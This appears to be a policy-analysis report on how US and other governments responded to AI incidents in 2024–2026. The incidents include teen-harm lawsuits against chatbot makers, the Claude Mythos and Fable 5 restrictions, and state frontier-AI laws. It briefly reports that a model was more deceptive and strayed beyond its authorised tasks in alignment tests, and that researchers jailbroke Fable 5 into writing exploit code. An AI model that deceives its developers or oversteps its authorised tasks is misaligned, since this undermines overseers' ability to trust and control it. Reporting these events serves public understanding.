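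State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The eight states coordinated and used the same outside lawyers, but each filed in its own courts. Counting Florida, courts in nine states could rule on much the same claims, probably on different dates.

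### Meta's chatbot rules

The third episode began on 14 August 2025, when Reuters reported, based on a leaked document, that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day. Within about two weeks, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version with parental controls.

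The document setting out Meta's chatbot rules was unusually strong evidence because it showed what the company had approved. In a lawsuit over a death, the family must prove that the chatbot contributed to it, and the company can dispute that for years. People could object to Meta's rules without proving that a particular child had been harmed.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with US states in a case about teenagers' addiction to Facebook and Instagram, not chatbots (AP, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the settlement may have encouraged attorneys general to pursue OpenAI, and many of their claims against the company resemble those against Meta.

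### The Senate hearing and new laws

Garcia, Raine and a third parent, using the name Jane Doe, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. *US Senate Hearing On 'Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots'* (Lima-Strong, 2025) called it lawmakers' first major hearing on chatbot safety. The hearing came three weeks after the Raines sued and almost a year after Garcia did.

The hearing also joined three separate stories into one. *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025), published by the office of Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, names Character.AI, ChatGPT and Meta together. Garcia, whose own case did not involve Meta, asked Congress to ban "romantic or sensual" chatbot output for children, using the phrase that Reuters had made famous a month earlier. Six weeks after the hearing, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act,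 which would ban AI companions for minors.

California acted sooner, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also give a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. People harmed by a company's violation of the law can sue the company.

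The Raine suit and Meta's rules cannot have inspired the bill, because Senator Steve Padilla had already introduced it in January 2025. The Garcia suit came three months before that, and Garcia campaigned for the bill. As with several deepfake laws, the later scandals probably helped a bill that was already moving. They were not enough to get a stricter bill on children's access to companion chatbots into law, and Newsom vetoed it on the same day.

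New York passed rules on companion chatbots in May 2025, also before the Raine suit. Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC opened an inquiry five days before the Senate hearing. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested their chatbots, limited children's use of them and made money from engagement (FTC, 2025). The commissioners approved the orders 3–0 under a power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders could produce information but not fines.

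On 14 October 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more serious demands, called civil investigative demands. These are a kind of subpoena the government uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays an account from a source familiar with the investigation, who said each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

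The 2026 subpoenas probably did not grow out of the youth cases. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) broke the news and connected the demands with those incidents. Two weeks earlier, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) had placed the investigation amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Anthropic also had not received one of the 2025 orders.

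The two subjects still overlap, because the Commission is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, which is also the basis of the state suits against OpenAI. Documents about safeguards and marketing could matter for children's safety, even if the Commission asked for them for another reason.

### Testing for repeated peaks

The table lists the main events in all three episodes and the time between them.

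| Date | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | – |
| 9 December 2024 | Two Texas parents sue Character.AI | 48 days |
| 20 May 2025 | Judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | 162 days |
| 14 August 2025 | Reuters reports on Meta's chatbot rules | 86 days |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | 12 days |
| 11 September 2025 | FTC sends orders to seven companies | 16 days |
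| 16 September 2025 | Parents testify in the Senate | 5 days |
| 13 October 2025 | California's law is signed | 27 days |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces limits for under-18s | 16 days |
| 6 November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | 8 days |
| 7 January 2026 | Character.AI and families agree to settle | 62 days |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | About 5 months |
| 12–14 October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy; eight states sue OpenAI | About 4 months |

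A single decline in attention after Garcia sued cannot explain the coverage in October 2026. On the slow-fading curve used earlier for ChatGPT's launch, most attention halves every three days and a small part halves every 60 days. If attention to Garcia's suit had followed that curve, it would have fallen to about one forty-thousandth of its first-day level by 14 October 2026, nearly two years later. But the bankruptcy and the state suits both made national news that week.

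If each event had drawn equal coverage on its first day and then followed the same curve, combined coverage just before the May 2025 ruling would have been about 3 per cent of that first-day level. Just before the Senate hearing it would have been 58 per cent, because three other events had happened in the previous five weeks. Coverage would have come in separate peaks until August 2025, stayed fairly steady that autumn, and returned to separate peaks in 2026.

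This is a prediction based on assumed half-lives. Confirming it would require a weekly count of articles, which would also show how high each peak was. The events certainly differed in size, since a senator questioning bereaved parents makes television news, while the choice of lead lawyers in San Francisco is mainly of interest to other lawyers.

The limited dated coverage fits the prediction. Fortune (2025) reported on the FTC's orders the morning after the Commission announced them, and Dupré covered the bankruptcy a day after the filing. The number of AI Incident Database entries on chatbots and self-harm also rose between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that coverage was not fading, although earlier lawsuits may have prompted reporters to look for more cases.

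The peaks are connected. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project state in their request to group the California cases that they filed Garcia's suit and later represented five other families against Character.AI. They also brought the seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, and KQED profiled his father six weeks later.

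Kuran and Sunstein would call these lawyers availability entrepreneurs. The danger may still be real, but a cluster of lawsuits does not mean that harm has suddenly increased.

### Polls on children and chatbots

Polls show that many teenagers use chatbots, but they do not show whether these cases changed what people think. The child-safety group Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025, before the Raine suit. Its report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), found that 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. In a Pew survey that autumn, 64 per cent of teenagers said they used chatbots, and about three in ten did so every day.

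Common Sense Media asked teenagers whether they had ever used AI companions, which it defined broadly, while Pew asked about using chatbots in general, so the lower figure in the autumn does not mean that the lawsuits put teenagers off. A fair test would have required asking teenagers or their parents the same question before and after August 2025.

Pew found that far fewer teenagers, 12 per cent, had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, but that is still more than two million young Americans.

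### Whether a few cases are a guide to the risk

The main objection to judging chatbots by these cases is that when millions of young people use a product, some will die by suicide whether or not it contributed. Lawyers also select the most disturbing cases, and conversations that persuade a teenager to seek help don't lead to lawsuits.

A figure in Raine's testimony shows how easily this can mislead. He cited Sam Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might be talking to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. Altman started from roughly 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that a tenth of the people who died had used ChatGPT, because about a tenth of the world did. The estimate would be the same if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, or even if it prevented some deaths. Finding out whether chatbots raise the risk would require comparing their users with similar people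 who did not use them.

Supporters reply that the lawsuits reveal evidence that would otherwise stay hidden. Raine wrote that it would have been an outrage if his family had never learned what happened. Court cases can also expose internal decisions. In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, victims and their families allege that OpenAI's public relations officials overruled safety staff who wanted to report the attacker's account to the authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this.

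That reply is convincing about how a chatbot can fail and what a company knew, but a lawsuit reveals only part of the evidence. Garcia learned through her suit that her son had written other messages in the minutes before his death. Her lawyers could read them, but she could not, because Character.AI claimed the messages were trade secrets. The settlement then ended the case before a trial could make more evidence public.

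Companies hold better data on how common dangerous conversations are. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show whether the chatbot helped or harmed them. From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often their companion chatbots referred users to crisis services, but not what happened to those users afterwards.

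## How governments react when a new model is the event

Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and scandals over fake nudes begin with harm to particular people. When a company reveals a much more capable model, most of the possible harm has not happened yet, and officials must judge the risk, often from evidence that the company itself supplies.

Governments may also learn more about a new model than the public does, and learn it sooner. Under the political scientist Thomas Birkland's definition, officials and the public learn of a focusing event at about the same time. But AI companies often brief governments before announcing a model, so a government can start to react before any news coverage.

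A new model can also lead officials to support opposite policies. A deepfake scandal rarely leads to calls for better deepfake tools, but a model that is unusually good at hacking can persuade one official that companies should release such models slowly, and another that America must build more of them before China does. In GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the US could risk holding models back only while China was months away from matching them. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at about seven months in April 2026. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, a government review that delayed a release by 90 days would use up about three of those months. A 30-day review would use up one, or less if it ran alongside the company's own preparations.

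### What survives of the response to ChatGPT

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 was a display of capability rather than a scandal, and the main government responses took about a year. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI 11 months later, on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that much computing at the time. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

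Two days later, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Britain and the US also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that would test such models.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring or credit scoring, but had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Negotiators added such rules in December 2023. Developers must document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold.

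ChatGPT was one of several causes of these measures. EU governments had started drafting provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT launched, and GPT-4 and the open letters of 2023 came before the summit and Biden's order.

| Response to ChatGPT | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI summits | Continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with less emphasis on safety since Paris in February 2025 |
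| UK AI Safety Institute | Still tests models, as the AI Security Institute |
| US AI Safety Institute | Still tests models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| Biden's executive order | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |

Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. Revoking it ended the duty to report on the largest models, but the American institute stayed open under its new name, so the government still employed people who could examine Claude Mythos when it appeared. On 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

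### April 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation that would largely have left companies free to compete with China. It called for federal agencies to have the technical capacity to understand advanced models and their national security implications, as GZERO Media noted, but gave them no power to delay a release.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 18 days later. According to the Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), the company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to around 40 organisations, mostly large technology companies, so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing.

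Few outsiders could check how dangerous the model was. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it and said it was a "step up" and could break into poorly defended systems. Some people in the industry suspected that Anthropic's warning was a marketing ploy. But Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had often accused Anthropic of scaring people, thought this warning was "more on the real side".

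Senior officials had heard about the danger before Anthropic announced Mythos. Vice-President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives about AI and cyberattacks a week before the announcement, according to a CNBC report relayed by Varghese (2026) in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*. A Wall Street Journal report, reposted by SarkariForms as *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, describes an April call in which Vance worried about attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. The reports' lists of executives overlap but differ, so there may have been two calls, or one that the reports dated differently. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* also traces Vance's concern to a White House briefing on Mythos rather than to news coverage.

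Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, then warned the heads of large banks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) dates the meeting to 7 April, the day of the announcement, while GZERO Media puts it three days later. Bloomberg's date is more likely, because Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that sources were describing the meeting to reporters by Thursday 9 April. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting and said it was meant to make sure the bankers knew about the risks.

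On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met officials at the White House, including its chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The White House called the talks "productive and constructive". Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration wanted wider access to the model for itself. But according to the Journal, it also asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more companies. Officials could cite the model's hacking ability as a reason either to use it or to contain it.

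By early May the administration was openly divided. Hassett compared the planned oversight of AI models to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes most government intervention in business, replied that such a system would overturn Trump's pro-growth policy. Sacks now complained that people were treating Mythos as an existential threat.

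### The order of 2 June

Donald Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but postponed it at the last moment. He said he disliked "certain aspects" of it, and PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he feared weakening America's technological lead. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) cites reports that Sacks and technology leaders had called him. These accounts are compatible, since Trump's concerns may have come from those calls.

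Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, 56 days after Anthropic's announcement. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the order was reportedly weaker than an earlier version, with the government's access to models cut from 90 days to 30 after lobbying. Mitchell described the postponed draft as broader than the signed order, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) called the two nearly identical. Both descriptions could be right if the length of access was the main change.

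The process in the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass it and so count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
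4. The developer and the government choose which partners get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which may happen weeks or months before its public release. News reports often described the 30 days as coming before public release, so government testers could see a model earlier than those reports implied.

All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly avoids authorising any licence or approval requirement. Much of the rest of the order concerns ordinary computer security, including a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

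In a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. But four weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" a model, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

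### The directive of 12 June

Lutnick approved Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public on 9 June. It had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days after the release, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any non-US national use either model. The order covered even foreigners inside the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

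Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger in any detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, at least eight, including much weaker ones, could write the exploit code.

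Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Still, the claim is specific, and Amazon and the government had the evidence they needed to dispute it. If the claim is right, the Amazon report showed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but no special danger from its abilities.

The government relaxed the rule in two steps. On 26 June it let a selected group use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained an additional classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The company reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests.

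Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the directive's use of export-control law unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick used laws on exporting sensitive technology to restrict the mere use of a model over the internet. The Commerce Department had stated in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

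### What was in force by December

In December 2026, the 2 June order was still in force, but the nationality restrictions of 12 June had ended five months earlier. No federal law required companies to submit models for testing before release, although some states had passed laws on frontier AI.

| Government action in 2026 | Days after Mythos announcement | Position in December |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 5 May | 28 | Voluntary |
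| Executive order, 2 June | 56 | In force; testing voluntary |
| Restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | 66 | Lifted on 30 June |
| Framework for voluntary testing, due 1 August | 116 | Complete but unpublished |

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials reviewed the framework with invited companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they did not plan to publish it. The order classified the hacking test and the threshold, but not the framework.

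The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued for documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration later refused to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

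Officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Journal. ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of how often companies use the 30-day process, or whether testing has ever delayed a release.

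### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was fighting the administration before Mythos appeared. It wanted the Pentagon to agree not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label no US company had received before. A judge blocked enforcement of Trump's instruction in March, but the wider legal dispute still continued in September, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

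Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the 12 June directive as another punishment. It applied to only one company, and the government did not restrict other models that apparently had the same capabilities. A week earlier, another directive had required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. Chatham House noted that some experts saw this as a response to the Pentagon dispute.

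But the dispute cannot explain most of the response to Mythos. Vance and Bessent questioned several companies, Bessent and Powell warned banks, and the 2 June order applies to every developer that chooses to take part. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. The jailbreak report came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with no obvious reason to help the Pentagon punish the company. The administration lifted the restrictions after a technical fix, while the Pentagon dispute was still unresolved.

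Anthropic may have received a legal order, and OpenAI a request, because Anthropic was less willing to cooperate. According to Bove, Politico reported that Amodei had resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If that explanation is right, bad relations made the directive harsher but were not the main reason for it.

Anthropic's publicity may have contributed too. The company had called Mythos too dangerous for general release, then sold a safer version of the newer model to the public. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Kahn, thought a company that kept describing its product as a weapon should have expected a government to believe it.

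### Whether public opinion moved

Polls taken before and after April found no large change in opinion. In the Annenberg panel, neither pessimism about AI nor demand for more regulation rose detectably between late winter and summer, and Quinnipiac's and Gallup's figures also barely changed. All of Annenberg's summer interviews took place after the order and the directive, so any increase in demand for regulation could have been a reaction to the government's actions rather than to Mythos.

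These polls could have missed a change of 2 or 3 points, or a larger one that faded within weeks. But the White House signed an order on pre-release testing 74 days after publishing its light-touch framework, and public opinion changed far less over that time.

Existing public opinion may still have made the order easier to sign. Nearly two-thirds of adults wanted more regulation before they had heard of Mythos, and McGuire told GZERO Media that opposing all regulation would soon be "politically untenable". This support helps to explain why officials could change course, but the private briefings better explain why they did so that spring.

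### Two autumn events

Two events in autumn 2026 raised similar dangers but drew different federal responses. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

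In some ways this was more worrying than the Fable 5 jailbreak, because the problem was GPT-6.1 Astra's own behaviour rather than a user deliberately working around its safeguards. But OpenAI had already stopped the release, so officials had nothing to recall. The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI in October as part of an investigation it had opened before the company shelved the model. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

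The other event came much closer to what Vance had feared in April. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, released emergency repairs for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the repairs. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) records that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

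By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left open, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) contained no reports of mass attacks. The useful work at that point was distributing repairs quickly, since restricting a model would not have repaired any websites. The June order had given this kind of work to its clearinghouse.

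Fable 5 drew the harshest response although it caused no known harm, while the PHP flaws exposed much of the web. The size of the danger therefore does not explain the differences in response well. Fable 5 stood out because the government could act against it immediately, by telling one American company to restrict one product.

### Overdue learning or erratic control

Supporters of the Mythos response thought the government was learning from evidence. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the response "a promising step in the right direction". He is not neutral, because Anthropic has given money to a political group he helps lead. Still, the main steps from April to 2 June followed a sensible sequence. Officials heard about a new danger, warned the banks at risk, talked to the companies and set up a way to test later models. This took about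 a sixth of the time the Biden administration took to produce its order after ChatGPT, although Biden's order was partly compulsory.

The main argument for calling the US response erratic is that ten days after Trump signed an order that avoided mandatory approval, his commerce secretary required a licence for two models already in use. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the directive "cartoonish" because the same government wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China. Chatham House noted that the EU lost access to Mythos within days of Anthropic offering it in early June. The directive thus cut off allies who wanted the model for defence, and the flaws it could find remained in their software.

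Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear, public standards. It objected that the directive met none of these conditions.

The new framework's secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the government has become more consistent. Officials have good reason to hide the details of a hacking test, since developers could train their models to pass it and attackers could learn from it. These risks do not explain why the rules for choosing trusted partners must also be secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not know which companies the framework covers or who gets early access.

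The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA for both helping to set the threshold and deciding which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. An outside check would make each review slower and more expensive, but it would show whether officials were holding Anthropic and its competitors to the same standard.

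## What makes a policy response last

The US restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended after 18 days, while the AI testing institute that Britain announced in November 2023 is still examining new models three years later. Political scientists were trying to explain such differences long before chatbots existed. Three useful theories from that work focus on who organises after an event, whether a proposal is ready, and how policy changes suddenly after long periods of stability.

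### Three theories of policy change

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Thomas Birkland examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of these focusing events changed the dominant issues on the agenda in their field. Interest groups then often try to expand or contain the issue. A response is therefore more likely when an organised group wants change and its opponents are weak. After the fake nudes of 2023, victims, parents and campaign groups kept pressing Congress for more than a year. No comparable group demanded a law after the Bing episode.

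Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much effect one will have. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, cites research suggesting that a single event seldom creates an opening for new policy. Openings tend to come as experience of similar events builds up. School shootings in the US draw great attention but often lead to no new law, partly because rival groups flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

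In John Kingdon's theory, timing matters because a policy window opens when three largely independent "streams" come together. The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention, the policy stream contains proposed solutions, and the politics stream includes the public mood, interest groups and which party holds power. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that people may need to prepare solutions before officials notice the problem, because attention often moves on before anyone can design one. Most windows close unused, but when one does produce a law, the theory predicts that the law's text will largely predate the event that opened the window.

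Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy stays much the same for years and then changes abruptly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) starts from the limits of attention. Specialists handle thousands of issues at once, out of the public eye, but Congress and the president can deal with only a few at a time. A small group can control an issue for decades if the public accepts the way it portrays the issue. Such a group controlled American nuclear power while people associated it with progress and expertise, and began to lose control when opponents presented it as dangerous.

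Once an issue reaches Congress and the president, each change can encourage more. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime all rose together. Federal spending on crime and justice then doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. AI has had press coverage and congressional hearings, but few Americans call it the country's most important problem.

This theory is the most informative about how long a policy response lasts. Attention fades, but the agencies and rules created during a burst of change often remain and shape policy for years. A reform that creates an institution should therefore outlast one that depends on officials' continued interest.

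### The AI cases compared

The table measures time from the first major report, lawsuit or announcement in each case. It dates a binding rule from the day the rule took effect, which can be after lawmakers passed it.

| Case | Days to first official act | Days to binding rule | Was a proposal ready? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot | None aimed at it | None | No | No law |
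| School deepfakes in Texas and New Jersey | About 90 | About 580 | A related House bill | Take It Down Act in force |
| Biden robocall | 0 | 17 | Yes, a 1991 law | Ruling in force |
| Taylor Swift images | 5 | No federal law | Partly | DEFIANCE Act awaits a House vote |
| South Korean deepfakes | 5 | 55 | Yes, a 2020 offence | Tougher law in force |
| Character.AI suit, response in California | About 90 | 436 | No | Companion chatbot law in force |
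| Grok "undressing" | Already under way | 34 in Britain, 333 in the EU | Yes, an unused offence and an unfinished bill | Both bans in force |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0 | 66 | No | Restrictions lifted; voluntary testing continues |

A fast first response did not guarantee a lasting policy. Officials acted within five days in five of the eight cases, but two of those, the Swift images and Mythos, have left no binding federal rule in place. The two slowest first responses, to school deepfakes and companion chatbots, both led to laws that are still in force.

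Having a law ready made more difference, as the deepfake cases showed. Where officials could build on an existing law, a binding rule took effect within 17 to 55 days. Mythos also led to a binding rule fairly quickly, but the rule rested on a disputed use of export law and did not last. In the Swift case, a ready proposal was not enough. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and policy streams had joined, but House leaders kept the politics stream from joining them.

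Eight famous cases cannot settle the question. Almost every law has some precursor, so calling one "ready" is partly a judgement made with hindsight. The rules are also new. The oldest, on robocalls, has been in force for less than three years, while Baumgartner and Jones studied changes over decades.

### State laws without a viral incident

A comparison that starts from famous incidents misses laws that didn't follow one. The three main state laws on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) provide a check on that comparison because no single viral incident explains them. Their texts came mostly from earlier bills.

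The first of those bills was California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024 to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. The bill alarmed prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he called for rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he convened a group of experts to advise on them.

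The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built SB 53 around these recommendations. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047 and recorded a 37–0 vote in the state Senate. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom announced the signing of SB 53 in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047.

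Several parts of SB 53 can be traced to particular sources:

- Newsom had objected that SB 1047 did not protect against risks from small developers. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* explains that Wiener therefore required transparency reports from all frontier developers, not just large ones.
- The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that the bill turned safety practices that leading companies had adopted voluntarily into legal duties.
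- Early drafts let the state's attorney general rewrite key definitions. The final version has a state department recommend changes to the legislature instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.
- The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Joe Biden's revoked executive order.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the state later overhauled it. From January 2027, the revised act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California gives developers 15 days to report critical incidents.

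Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that much of the law is modelled on the California and New York laws. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits, which no other state does. California's SB 1047 would have required such audits too, but it failed in 2024, two years before Illinois enacted its law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York had initially passed a similar requirement. The auditors will check whether companies follow their own published plans for managing catastrophic risks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirement takes effect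 in January 2028, a year after the law's first provisions.

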